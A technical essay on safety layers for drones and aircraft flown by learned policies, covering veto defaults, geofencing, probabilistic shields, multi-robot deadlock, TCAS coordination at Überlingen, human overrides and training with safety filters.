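If real conflicts occur once in 1,000 hours, an operator reviewing the log would find 360 false vetoes for each necessary one. Reducing that to one false veto per conflict would require an error rate of one in 36 million checks.

A drone that brakes to a stop and then accelerates again at 4 m/s² loses five seconds. With 360 false vetoes for each real conflict, these delays add up to half an hour, which most operators would accept. If the layer opened a parachute instead, false vetoes would end a flight early every 2.8 hours on average, which would make a delivery service unworkable.

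False alarms also come in runs. A three-second satellite glitch can trigger false alarms on 30 checks in a row but cause only one interruption. If all false alarms came in runs of 30, the same error rate would mean one interruption every 83 hours, or 12 for each real conflict. Estimating how often the layer will interrupt therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster as well as the error rate per check.

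A break-even calculation puts the premises together. Let $p$ be the probability that an undecided action would cause a breach, $C$ the cost of the breach and $c$ the cost of a needless veto. If a veto would prevent the breach, blocking is better when

$$p > \frac{c}{C + c}$$

Suppose an operator considers crossing a school's fence as bad as losing 1,000 half-hour flights, or 1.8 million seconds of flight time. Braking loses five seconds, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a crossing exceeds 1 in 360,000. Deploying a parachute loses a whole flight, so it is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds about 1 in 1,000.

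### When the policy and the layer fail together

Permissive defaults rely on the policy being nearly always right. The main argument against them is that this is true only on average, and most of the decisions in that average are easy. A layer tends to be undecided when a sensor has degraded, the vehicle is flying outside its usual range of speeds, or another aircraft is behaving strangely, and a learned policy has usually had little practice in such states. The Marabou analysis of a collision avoidance network found a similar weakness at the minimum separation, where the network had trained too little.

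Suppose one in a million of all proposed actions would cause a breach, but one in 100 of those the layer cannot judge would. The rate for undecided cases is high enough to justify opening a parachute and losing the flight, while the overall rate is too low to justify even a five-second delay from braking.

The same overlap determines how many conflicts a permissive default misses. Suppose again that conflicts come once in 1,000 hours and that the layer is undecided 0.1 per cent of the time. If conflicts are no more likely when the layer is undecided, the default misses one every million hours. If half of all conflicts arise when the layer is undecided, it misses one every 2,000 hours, 500 times as often.

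The argument for blocking also rests on a weak premise, that the substitute action is better than the policy's. The slow aeroplane that stalls in its escape turn is a counterexample. A restrictive default makes most sense when the policy tends to err in the same situations that leave the check undecided, and the vehicle has a response that works without the missing information. Braking is often such a response, but a hard turn at low speed is not. Engineers can measure how closely errors and undecided checks coincide by recording every undecided check in simulation and comparing the policy's error rate in those cases with its overall rate.

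The premise about switching systems off also needs adjusting for a learned policy. A neural network cannot turn the safety layer off, and an unexpected manoeuvre doesn't disorient it as it might a pilot. But the company that operates the drone can still disable the layer or loosen its limits if it keeps disrupting deliveries.

### Auto GCAS and the nuisance budget

Auto GCAS is the best-documented example of a permissive default. According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, its designers ranked three requirements:

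1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

The system's purpose therefore has the lowest priority. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL Project, which is developing open-source versions of the system, explains what the ranking means in practice. If the system cannot verify the aircraft's attitude (its orientation), it inhibits itself, because a pull-up based on a wrong attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing if it cannot establish that there is a danger or that intervening would make the aircraft safer. The project warns that repeated false pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot and cause the kind of accident the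 system is meant to prevent.

The designers ran flight tests to measure what pilots count as interference. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The designers used the results to find the point after which pilots would no longer regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance. The *nuisance budget* is the time between that point and the last moment at which a full-strength recovery would just clear the ground. Earlier work had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but Lyons and colleagues found that a single equation based on time gave a good approximation.

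In an invented example, a jet diving at 30° and 200 m/s loses 100 m of height every second. A 5 g pull-up takes about another 135 m, ignoring the time needed to roll level and build up the load. With a nuisance budget of 1.5 seconds, the system must start the recovery between 285 m and 135 m above the ground. Terrain map errors, navigation errors and computing delays all have to fit into that 150 m, so exaggerating the allowance for navigation error leaves less room for the others. If the allowances do not fit, the system will sometimes pull up too late, because the ranking rules out pulling up early. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the crashes in the historical record.

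Lyons and colleagues then interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, and their trust matters because pilots can turn the system off. They also valued two arrows on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches, and a manoeuvre that matched their training. The interviews support the premise that interference reduces trust, but they covered only attitudes, not how often pilots in ordinary squadrons turned the system off.

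Air Combat Command reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory's testing before the system entered service included 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. In December, NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals as minimums when announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system. Two of the saved pilots had passed out over Nevada, about six months apart, and the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, according to Popular Science. The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 with the system had flown into the ground under control in more than eight years.

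Cases where the layer prevented a crash show that it works when it has enough information, but they are little evidence about the default, which applies only when the layer lacks that information. The absence of crashes in those situations is better evidence, because a default that let too much through would eventually cause one.

Doing nothing has worked, plausibly because the pilot and the system rarely fail at the same time. A pilot who faints in a hard turn does not cause a sensor fault or a gap in the terrain map, and when the system inhibits itself, a trained pilot is usually flying. With a learned policy, a single cause can make both the policy and the layer fail. If they share a camera, low sun could mislead the policy and leave the layer undecided at the same moment. A permissive default then gives control to the policy that the layer was meant to supervise.

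### DJI's no-fly zones become warnings

In January 2025 the drone maker DJI moved from a mainly restrictive default to a permissive one for its drones in the United States. It had introduced its geofencing system voluntarily in 2013. By late 2015 DJI was preparing a mandatory update for the United States and Europe and working with a data company to add temporary restrictions, such as those over sports stadiums (Fortune, 2015).

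Typically, the software had the drone's position and the map but could not determine whether the pilot had permission to fly there. The old system blocked take-off in restricted zones unless the pilot obtained an unlocking code, which caused false vetoes for people with good reasons to fly. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a Colorado government page, gave public safety agencies a template for requesting an unlock by letter on headed paper.

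Since 13 January 2025, DJI's app has shown the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on official Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data (DJI, 2025). The app alerts the pilot but no longer stops the flight, as Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* confirms. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries during 2024. It argued that the operator bears final responsibility and that Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity, now makes enforcement much easier. In a follow-up post, DJI described the system as a tool for education, not enforcement.

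A former member of a counter-drone team, writing in Commercial UAV News, agreed that responsibility lies with the pilot but expected more incursions. Pilots could get around the old block with a code or a software hack, but it often delayed them. On dozens of occasions the team had detected drones switching off and on inside restricted airspace while their pilots tried to work out why the motors would not start, which gave police time to find the pilots before take-off. The writer also doubted that Remote ID could replace the block, because of technical limits and because compliance would probably be low among owners of older drones.

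There is little evidence of the change's effect. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) linked the debate to a collision between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft that January, but one collision so close to the change cannot show its effect. DroneXL (2026) reported a record 218 drone incursions over wildfires. Attributing that figure to the change would require knowing how many fires there were, how many drones were flying nearby and how many of those drones DJI had made.

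DJI's reasoning transfers poorly to a learned policy. A policy that has no input for a warning will ignore it and fly on. Fines also work differently. The FAA can fine operators up to $75,000 per violation, which gives a human pilot a reason to turn back. With an autonomous drone, the fine can influence only the company, which would have to respond by improving the policy or restoring the block. The lesson about missing information does transfer. Much of the trouble with the old zones came from authorised flights that the software could not recognise, and a layer that receives permissions electronically before take-off would avoid those false vetoes without becoming permissive.

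### How recent shields set their thresholds

A probabilistic shield sets its default numerically, through the risk it will accept and how it treats uncertainty about that risk. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, the limit is 20 per cent, but the data place an action's risk only somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent. A *robust* shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower figure and allows it. When data are scarce, the robust shield is therefore restrictive by default and the optimistic shield permissive.

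Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent in a grid world where an agent crossing slippery tiles could slide into lava. Over five training runs for each setting, both shields kept violations low and led to high rewards early. Without a shield, the agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. They set the threshold to zero in a second world, where an opponent tried to catch the agent. This was feasible because safe actions remained even under the shield's worst-case assumption about the opponent's moves. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture effectively.

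Thresholds of this size are far too loose for a geofence over a school. If an operator wants at most one breach per million flight hours and divides that risk evenly over 36,000 checks an hour, the operator can allow a breach probability of less than 3 in 100 billion per check. The real requirement is less strict because risks at successive checks overlap, but a limit for the whole flight, as in the violation budget, is easier to interpret.

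The lookahead can matter as much as the threshold. Brorholt and colleagues kept the threshold at 5 per cent and varied the number of steps over which the shield calculated risk. In one simulated test, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. The figures are averages over 100 training runs:

| Lookahead (steps) | Episodes that ended in a breach | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
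| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

With a lookahead of six steps, the agent could accept a risk of nearly 5 per cent again and again. For a drone that decides ten times a second, 100 steps is ten seconds. That is long enough to brake from 20 m/s, which takes five and a half seconds, but it may not be long enough for a conflict with another aircraft.

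A simpler aircraft test exposed a problem with the fallback. The agent had to keep a minimum vertical distance from another aircraft that changed altitude at random. With the standard settings, about 8 per cent of episodes ended in a breach despite the 5 per cent threshold, and a longer lookahead made no difference because each episode lasted only 20 steps. The shield rarely found an action that met the threshold, so it mostly used its fallback, which allows any action within one percentage point of the least risky one. The aircraft's random movements took more data to learn than the fixed obstacles in the other tests.

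The robust setting was not always safer in that test. Early in training, the agent found an imperfect route and flew it often, which gave the shield plenty of data about it. Less familiar routes looked worse only because their risk was less certain, so the shield kept the agent on the first route even where a safer one may have existed. A restrictive default can therefore keep an agent on a mediocre option when every option carries some risk.

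Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found a clearer advantage for caution in three simulated environments, two of them games. They estimated each action's effects from 10 to 20,000 samples. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when samples were few. Robust shields met that level but earned lower rewards, which rose with more data. In some cases with little data, the researchers could not build a robust shield because no policy was safe under every model that fitted the samples. They measured safety over 15 episodes in each of three runs. Even 45 episodes without a breach would be compatible with a true breach rate of about 6 per cent, so the assurance of safety comes mainly from the proof.

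Robust shields need so much data because an event that has never occurred may still be possible. If a drone has braked successfully in all 1,000 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

### Defaults that tighten near a boundary

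A layer doesn't need the same default everywhere. If a drone loses its position estimate in the middle of a large field, the last good estimate may still rule out a breach for several seconds. The layer can let the policy continue for that long and then brake.

Suppose the last estimate put the drone 200 m from the fence, flying straight at it at 20 m/s. If the policy could accelerate at 4 m/s² while the estimate is missing, and the layer allows for the usual half-second delay and 5 m of position error, the layer must order braking within 2.6 seconds for the drone to stop inside the fence. At 100 m the limit is 0.8 seconds, and at 65 m it is zero. If the layer also prevents the drone from accelerating while the estimate is missing, the limit at 200 m rises to 6.7 seconds. If wind is ignored, the full guarantee still holds, because the layer passes actions only while the drone could recover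 from every position and speed it could have reached. Short satellite glitches far from the fence then cause no vetoes.

The fixed-wing aircraft can wait in the same way. At 25 m/s it needs about 140 m to turn away from a fence ahead, including one second to roll and 5 m of error, so from 300 m away it can wait 6.4 seconds before turning. But its backup is to circle, and the wind can carry the circle towards the fence, so the layer should first use the compass to fly away from the fence for a while.

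There are fewer safe defaults when traffic data are missing. A helicopter last seen 1,000 m away and able to fly at 60 m/s could come within 100 m of an approaching drone in 11 seconds. If the drone brakes to a hover, the time rises only to about 14 seconds. A restrictive default should probably include a descent or a landing, because stopping leaves the drone in the helicopter's path.

The default can also vary with the severity of the response. In the break-even example, braking was worthwhile above a risk of 1 in 360,000, and a parachute only above 1 in 1,000. One layer can follow both limits, braking whenever it cannot show that an action is safe and opening the parachute only on strong evidence that braking will not be enough. Better escape options also reduce false vetoes. The FAA VAIL Project gives slower aircraft at least three manoeuvres, a straight climb and climbing turns to the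 left and right, so the system can wait to intervene while any of them would still clear the ground.

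## Symmetric vetoes: when two aircraft or two rules can each say no

A veto is straightforward when one layer checks one policy against one rule. It becomes harder when two aircraft, or two rules, have equal power to block an action and nothing determines which gives way. "Symmetric veto" has no fixed meaning in the literature, but the term can cover three situations:

- Two aircraft run the same separation rule, and each can refuse to let the distance shrink.
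- One layer enforces two rules of equal rank, and each rule can block the only actions that the other permits.
- One layer applies the same veto to a human's commands as to a learned policy's, so the human cannot overrule it.

### Two drones with the same rule

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analysed robots that each have a simple controller, which drives straight towards a goal, and a safety layer that projects its commands. They use the simplest separation barrier, $h = d^2 - D^2$, with $d$ the distance between two robots and $D$ the minimum separation. If the robots approach each other at speeds $c_1$ and $c_2$, $h$ falls at a rate of $2d(c_1 + c_2)$, so the barrier condition becomes

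$$c_1 + c_2 \leq \frac{\gamma\,(d^2 - D^2)}{2d}$$

The robots split the duty to avoid each other equally, so each may close at no more than

$$\frac{\gamma\,(d^2 - D^2)}{4d}$$

In the earlier head-on example, the drones start 500 m apart, each flying at 20 m/s, and $D$ is 100 m. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2 per second. The limit at 500 m is 24 m/s, so neither layer intervenes at first. The limit falls to 20 m/s at 424 m, 7.5 m/s at 200 m, just under 1 m/s at 110 m and zero at 100 m. After about 24 seconds the drones are 110 m apart and barely moving, although both policies still command 20 m/s. Neither drone has broken a rule, but they are in a deadlock, because the layers veto every proposed action that would make progress.

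Grover and colleagues prove that two robots facing each other on a straight line, each with its goal beyond the other's starting point, always stop like this, however hard their controllers drive them towards their goals (the controllers' gains). If one drone commands 20 m/s and the other 10 m/s, the first drone's layer intervenes at 424 m and the second's at 241 m. They still stop 100 m apart, but in a different place.

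The proof relies on a controller that always steers straight toward the goal. The layer limits only the closing speed, so it would allow a command to move sideways. A learned policy might fly around the other drone if it had practised such encounters, but would probably keep heading for the goal if it had trained alone.

A lasting deadlock also requires exact alignment. If the drones' tracks are offset by 1 m when they reach the 100 m limit, a small part of each command points sideways, and the drones begin to slide around each other. The sideways part grows as they move, and they are abreast after about 13 seconds. Grover and colleagues found that sensor noise made the required alignment hard to achieve with two wheeled robots, so they had to start the robots in a simulated deadlock. In open air, a two-drone deadlock is therefore more likely to cause a delay than a permanent standstill.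 But in a corridor less than 100 m wide, two drones at the same height cannot pass each other without breaking the separation rule, however they are aligned.

Deadlock is a more practical problem with three robots. In the experiments, three robots deadlocked when they started at the corners of a triangle and had to cross its centre, and someone had to free them by hand. The number of possible deadlock arrangements also grows quickly with the number of robots. The researchers counted four for three robots and 18 for four, and their formula for the minimum gives about two million for ten.

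### Aircraft that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft has to turn until little of its velocity is toward the other aircraft. At 25 m/s and 200 m apart, the 7.5 m/s limit requires a heading at least 73° away from the direction of the other aircraft. At 100 m, the heading must be at least 90° away.

If both aircraft turn right, they pass each other. If one turns left and the other right, they fly side by side in the same direction. Each policy keeps commanding a turn back towards its goal, which lies beyond the other aircraft, and each layer keeps blocking the turn. After ten minutes they are 15 km off course. This is a livelock, in which aircraft keep moving without making progress. Aircraft that repeatedly turn away, turn back and meet again are also in a livelock. Grover and colleagues did not analyse livelock, because the robots in their simulations, which could stop, never oscillated.

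### Breaking the tie

Identical safety layers in symmetrical positions give symmetrical commands. In open air these commands can resolve the conflict, because two aircraft that meet head-on can both turn right. In a corridor too narrow for two, one aircraft has to back out, and identical layers with identical information cannot determine which one. Fixing this requires a shared convention or a difference between the aircraft.

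Under the rules of the air, aircraft that meet head-on both turn right, and when paths cross, the aircraft that has the other on its right gives way. This works for two aircraft, but three drones that approach the same point from evenly spaced directions each have another on their right, so all three give way. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage and colleagues, 2023) reports that many methods with a preset rule, such as turning right or circling clockwise, do not extend beyond three robots.

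Their review covers several alternatives. Random nudges need no communication and work for any number of robots, but lengthen the paths. Grover and colleagues add that a nudge can break the separation rule, and that the robots may return to deadlock because the same controller is still running. Serving robots in order of arrival causes long waits when several arrive together. Auctions, in which robots bid to go first, require a communication link.

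Grover and colleagues propose a planned manoeuvre instead. When the robots have almost stopped but are still far from their goals, they circle each other at exactly the minimum distance until they have swapped places, then continue. The researchers prove that two robots will not deadlock again. Drones 100 m apart would each fly a half-circle of 157 m. Both must recognise the deadlock and start the same manoeuvre, and they need enough room to complete it.

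*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) changes only the robots' speeds. When two robots are about to reach the same point at the same time, one slows down so that the other can clear it first. If each robot has length $l$ and is a distance $d$ from that point, one must be faster than the other by a factor of about $1 + l/d$. For drones with $l$ set to 100 m, this ratio is 1.25 when they are 400 m away and 2 when they are 100 m away, so an early adjustment can be much smaller. Keeping the drones 100 m apart throughout a right-angled crossing requires a larger speed difference, as in the earlier example where one drone slowed from 20 to just under 14 m/s.

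In simulations of two quadrotors at a doorway and an intersection, both drones reached their goals in all 50 runs of each scenario. With the barrier but no speed adjustment, they collided every time. The simulator updated the first drone before the second in every cycle, and the second was the one that slowed, so the update order may have helped break the tie. The proof that the adjustment is unique also requires unequal starting speeds. Chandra and colleagues, who use a similar method, hold an auction when the speeds are exactly equal. If the drones meet head-on along a single line, they cannot pass each other by changing speed.

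Giving one aircraft more of the avoidance duty is not enough by itself to break the tie. In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), robots divided the duty in proportion to their maximum acceleration and still reached deadlock. In the head-on drone example, the total closing allowance is zero at the minimum separation, so each drone's share is zero however the allowance is divided.

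In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) replace a fixed order of priority with a table of numbers that describes how strongly each robot yields to each of the others, and they derive conditions that rule out deadlock. In their simulations, the robots kept coordinating when some of them failed. But the conditions apply to the main controller as well as to the table. An engineer who wanted the guarantee against deadlock for a learned policy would have to prove that the policy meets those conditions, and a safety layer is supposed to make that kind of proof unnecessary.

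### Coordinated manoeuvres and the Überlingen collision

When two airliners come too close, their Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS) agree directly by radio on opposite manoeuvres, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number, an arbitrary tie-breaker, reverses its choice.

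An instruction to descend is safe only if the other aircraft does not descend too. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, reports that they obeyed within seven seconds. TCAS then told them to climb, but they kept descending, and the controller repeated the instruction to descend. They ignored a later TCAS instruction to climb faster.

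The 757's crew obeyed TCAS. They received its instruction to descend at 21:34:56 and switched off the autopilot about two seconds later, according to the accident archive BAAA. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the instruction, at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

Either plan would probably have worked alone. If the 757 had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, TCAS would have separated them. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after the same mistake. One descended on a controller's instruction despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other descended on a TCAS instruction.

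The German investigators, as quoted by FlightGlobal, concluded that the design of TCAS allows only one response to its instructions, which is to follow them, even against a controller's orders or the right-of-way rules. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports the position of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. A later version of TCAS was better at reversing an instruction when the other aircraft did not comply.

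Safety layers that coordinate need the same commitment. Once two layers have coordinated opposite manoeuvres, each must block conflicting commands from every source, including the policy and a remote operator. They also need a plan for when the other aircraft has no compatible layer or does not fly its assigned manoeuvre.

### Assuming that the other aircraft will not yield

A layer can take on the whole duty of keeping separation, so that it doesn't rely on the other aircraft's cooperation. It subtracts the other aircraft's speed from the total closing speed that the barrier allows. The table gives each drone's limit in the head-on example. A negative limit means the drone has to back away.

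| Distance between drones | Limit with equal duty | Limit if the other keeps coming at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 424 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 300 m | 13.3 m/s | 6.7 m/s |
| 241 m | 10 m/s | 0 |
| 200 m | 7.5 m/s | −5 m/s |
| 100 m | 0 | −20 m/s |

This keeps the drones apart without any agreement if the yielding drone can fly backwards as fast as the other one approaches and has room to do so. If both drones make the same assumption, they still deadlock, but they stop 241 m apart instead of 100 m and so take up more airspace.

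A layer could use the other drone's measured speed instead of assuming 20 m/s, but this can cause oscillation. Suppose two drones are 200 m apart, each flying toward the other at 20 m/s, and can change speed instantly. Each layer subtracts the other drone's 20 m/s from the allowed closing speed of 15 m/s and orders its own drone to retreat at 5 m/s. In the next cycle, each layer measures the other drone retreating and allows its own to advance at 20 m/s. Real drones change speed more slowly, but they can still alternate between yielding and advancing. Grover and colleagues mention the same weakness in an older method that keeps a robot's velocity out of the range that would lead to a collision, and note that dividing responsibility for avoidance between the robots fixed it.

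A good way to test a one-sided veto is to use an opponent that never yields. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, trained one by reinforcement learning. The pursuer and the evader were identical drones of about 40 grams in an arena 3.6 m by 4.8 m, and the pursuer won by coming within 15 cm. The team flew 42 real flights with various pairings. The best pursuer had these results:

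| Evader | Flights | Captures | Average length of flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 5 | 5 | 2.5 s |
| Flying in a circle | 5 | 5 | 1.9 s |
| Steering away from the pursuer and the walls | 5 | 4 | 5.7 s |
| Policy trained by the same method | 5 | 5 | 4.3 s |

Hovering, the usual backup manoeuvre for a multirotor, gave no protection. Using a fixed formula to steer away, the evasive method most like a safety layer, failed in four of five flights. The walls helped the pursuer because an evader that can only retreat soon runs out of room.

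None of the evaders had a safety layer, and ordinary traffic does not chase drones, so the experiment does not show how often a one-sided veto would fail in normal use. Engineers could fit an evader with a safety layer and measure how long it kept its distance, first from an aircraft that holds its course and then from a pursuer like the one in the experiment.

### A fence on one side and an aircraft on the other

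Two rules in one layer can conflict even if each is easy to satisfy alone. Suppose a drone flies along a fence at 20 m/s, 40 m inside it. A helicopter flies beside the drone at the same forward speed, 150 m away on the side away from the fence, and drifts towards the fence at 10 m/s. The minimum separation is 100 m.

Let $u$ be the drone's sideways speed towards the fence, $x$ its distance from the fence and $d$ its distance from the helicopter. If the layer controls $u$ directly and applies the barrier condition to both distances with $\gamma$ = 0.2 per second, it requires

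$$10 - 0.2\,(d - 100) \;\leq\; u \;\leq\; 0.2\,x$$

The separation rule sets the lower limit on speed and the fence sets the upper limit. At first, any speed from 0 to 8 m/s satisfies both. Once the helicopter is within 150 m of the fence ($x + d < 150$ m), no speed satisfies both, wherever the drone is between them. The helicopter reaches that point after four seconds.

The drone can still escape. Ignoring any delay, if it brakes at 4 m/s² from that moment and moves towards the fence as fast as the fence rule allows, it falls 50 m behind the helicopter in five seconds and stays just over 100 m away throughout. The two conditions don't account for this option because braking has no immediate effect on either distance. A layer that simulates backup manoeuvres could find it, but only if those manoeuvres include braking while moving sideways.

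*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that this can happen even if every robot cooperates. In its example, two robots approach a third from opposite sides. To keep the required distance, each outer robot must brake as hard as it can while the middle one accelerates away from it just as hard. The middle robot cannot accelerate in both directions at once, so no set of commands satisfies the barriers for all pairs of robots, even though each barrier can be satisfied alone.

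*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) trains the policy to avoid "leaky corners", states in which an agent must break at least one rule, while a safety layer handles individual conflicts. This is sensible in dense traffic, but safety then depends partly on the policy, which weakens the claim that a safety layer protects the aircraft whatever the policy proposes.

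### Ranking the rules or softening one

The designer can rank the rules, so that the safety layer drops the lower-ranked one when it cannot satisfy both. In the helicopter example, suppose the drone does not brake. If separation ranks first, the drone stays more than 100 m from the helicopter but crosses the fence after about eight seconds. If the fence ranks first, the helicopter comes within 100 m slightly before the eight-second mark.

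The right order depends on what the fence protects. It is better to enter an empty field than to risk hitting a helicopter, but if the fence surrounds a tower, crossing it could cause a crash. Eurocontrol's policy similarly ranks avoiding the ground above TCAS instructions, and TCAS instructions above a controller's orders. A designer therefore has to rank each fence separately. The guarantee for a lower-ranked rule holds only while no higher-ranked rule conflicts with it.

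Softening a rule means letting the layer break it slightly at a cost. The layer adds an amount $s$, called slack, to the rule's limit and a penalty $p s^2$ to the quantity it minimises. A solution then exists even when the strict rules conflict, but the layer also uses some slack when there is no conflict. If the policy pushes towards the fence at a speed $v$, the softened layer chooses

$$s = \frac{v - 0.2\,x}{1 + p}$$

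which is greater than zero whenever the fence rule restricts the policy. With $v$ = 10 m/s and $p$ = 100, the drone comes to rest 0.5 m beyond the fence, even with no other aircraft nearby. A larger penalty shortens this distance but never reduces it to zero.

The designer can compensate by moving the limit 0.5 m inwards. Rostomyan and colleagues take this approach, proving an upper bound on the slack in their method and enlarging the safety margin to cover it. Part of the slack remains however large the penalty is, because a robot's braking force is limited. A larger margin works well when there is room for it, but it doesn't help if the drone is already trapped between a fence and a helicopter.

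Molnar and colleagues simulated an aircraft avoiding two fences and another aircraft, using the smooth minimum to combine the constraints. The aircraft kept the required 30 m from the other aircraft and 15 m from the fences, but the layer never handed back control. The aircraft ended up flying parallel to a fence because its intended route lay on the other side. The simulation did not test a direct conflict, because the aircraft needed to turn left and right at different times.

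A simpler version adjusted only the velocity the autopilot had to follow. It also kept every rule, but it slowed and turned without climbing or descending. Both aircraft were at the same height, so climbing or descending would have been equally good, and nothing in the formula favoured either.

The same kind of symmetry is more serious when two rules conflict. In the velocity version, each rule pushes the aircraft away from its own limit, and the rule with the smaller margin has more weight. If a fence and an intruder are on exactly opposite sides with equal margins, the two pushes cancel and the formula passes the proposed velocity unchanged. Near this balance point, the corrections can be very large. A layer that merges its rules into one number therefore needs a separate check that the rules have not cancelled each other.

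In one simulation, Molnar and colleagues tested the layer with a learned policy, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network flew a detailed model of the modified F-16 towards another aircraft, and the layer steered it clear. The test did not include a geofence, so the team has not yet shown a learned policy flying under both rules at once in the detailed model.

### Whether a human may override the layer

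A safety layer can treat a human's commands exactly as it treats a learned policy's, as in the F-16 tests where the pilot could not exceed the limits. Alternatively, the layer can let the human overrule it.

The case against an override is strongest in the last seconds before a collision. In the head-on drone example, a remote operator would have ten seconds to notice the problem, understand it and act, perhaps over a slow radio link. An override could undo a coordinated manoeuvre, as the human instructions did at Überlingen. It also gives a confused operator, or an attacker who has taken over the radio link, a way around every rule.

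The case for an override is that a layer enforces only the rules and data it has. A drone with a failing motor might need to land in an empty sports ground that its map marks as forbidden. The map may be out of date, or the police may have authorised the flight. In such cases a layer that is working correctly can block the safest action, and a person may have the information it lacks. An override, such as the off switch for the F-16's ground collision system, also helps if the layer is faulty.

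Accident reports cannot settle the question. In another case, reported by the Swiss accident investigators, SUST, an Air France crew climbed by mistake when they should have descended, creating a risk of collision with a Lufthansa aircraft. The Lufthansa crew did not obey a TCAS instruction to climb, while the Air France pilot dived to get clear. Investigators study cases like this because something went wrong. If a crew ignores a bad instruction and nothing happens, there may be no investigation, so accident reports probably understate how often an override helps. A fair comparison would need records of every override, including the uneventful ones.

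The arguments apply to different rules and different times, so a single policy for all overrides is a poor choice. An operator has good reason to change a geofence, and usually enough time to do it. The operator could open one zone for ten minutes while the layer keeps enforcing separation and every other fence. Once two aircraft have begun a coordinated avoidance manoeuvre, the layer should refuse any override that would reverse it, unless the manoeuvre would take an aircraft into the ground or an obstacle.

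The learned policy must not be able to trigger the override. If the policy and the operator send commands through the same channel, the layer cannot distinguish between them. The override therefore needs its own authenticated channel, and the layer should record who used the override, which rule they changed and when the change expires.

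## Training the policy with the safety layer on or off

An engineer can train a policy without a safety layer and add the layer before the first real flight, or train the policy with the layer already correcting its actions. Training without the layer is simpler, and crashes in a simulator do no damage, but the finished policy has not been trained with corrections. Training with the layer includes those corrections and makes it safer to train on a real vehicle, because the layer blocks the dangerous actions the policy tries while learning. However, the policy may never learn to stay safe without the layer.

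### Adding the layer to a finished policy

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, used quadrotors in an indoor cage to imitate a spacecraft circling and inspecting another. The policy had to view 99 points on the target while using little fuel. It trained without any safety rules. For the flights, the researchers added a layer that projected its commands onto those allowed by six rules, including a speed limit that tightened near the target. At the starting distance of 48 m, the limit was 0.3 m/s.

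The same policy controlled the craft with and without the layer. With it, the layer often intervened to enforce the speed limits, and the craft flew a slightly closer orbit, missed some of the points and used 10 m/s less delta-V. Delta-V is the total change in speed that the thrusters produce, and is the usual measure of fuel use in space. The training reward gave one inspected point the same weight as 1 m/s of delta-V. By that measure, the layer improved the flight unless it made the craft inspect over ten fewer points.

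In those flights, the policy and safety layer controlled a simulated spacecraft, and the quadrotor only followed the spacecraft's path. When the researchers fed the quadrotor's measured position back to the policy, the thrust became jittery and the quadrotor drifted towards a wall of the cage, where a separate safety layer stopped it. This happened with and without the spacecraft's safety layer, so noise in the position measurements probably caused it.

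A policy trained without a layer may also push repeatedly against a limit while the layer pushes it back, which engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig tested this on a small Crazyflie quadrotor in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024). A policy trained without their filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on. A policy trained with the filter, and with a penalty for each correction, flew more smoothly and accurately. The first policy had not been penalised for breaking the limits either, so the comparison does not separate the filter's effect from the penalty's.

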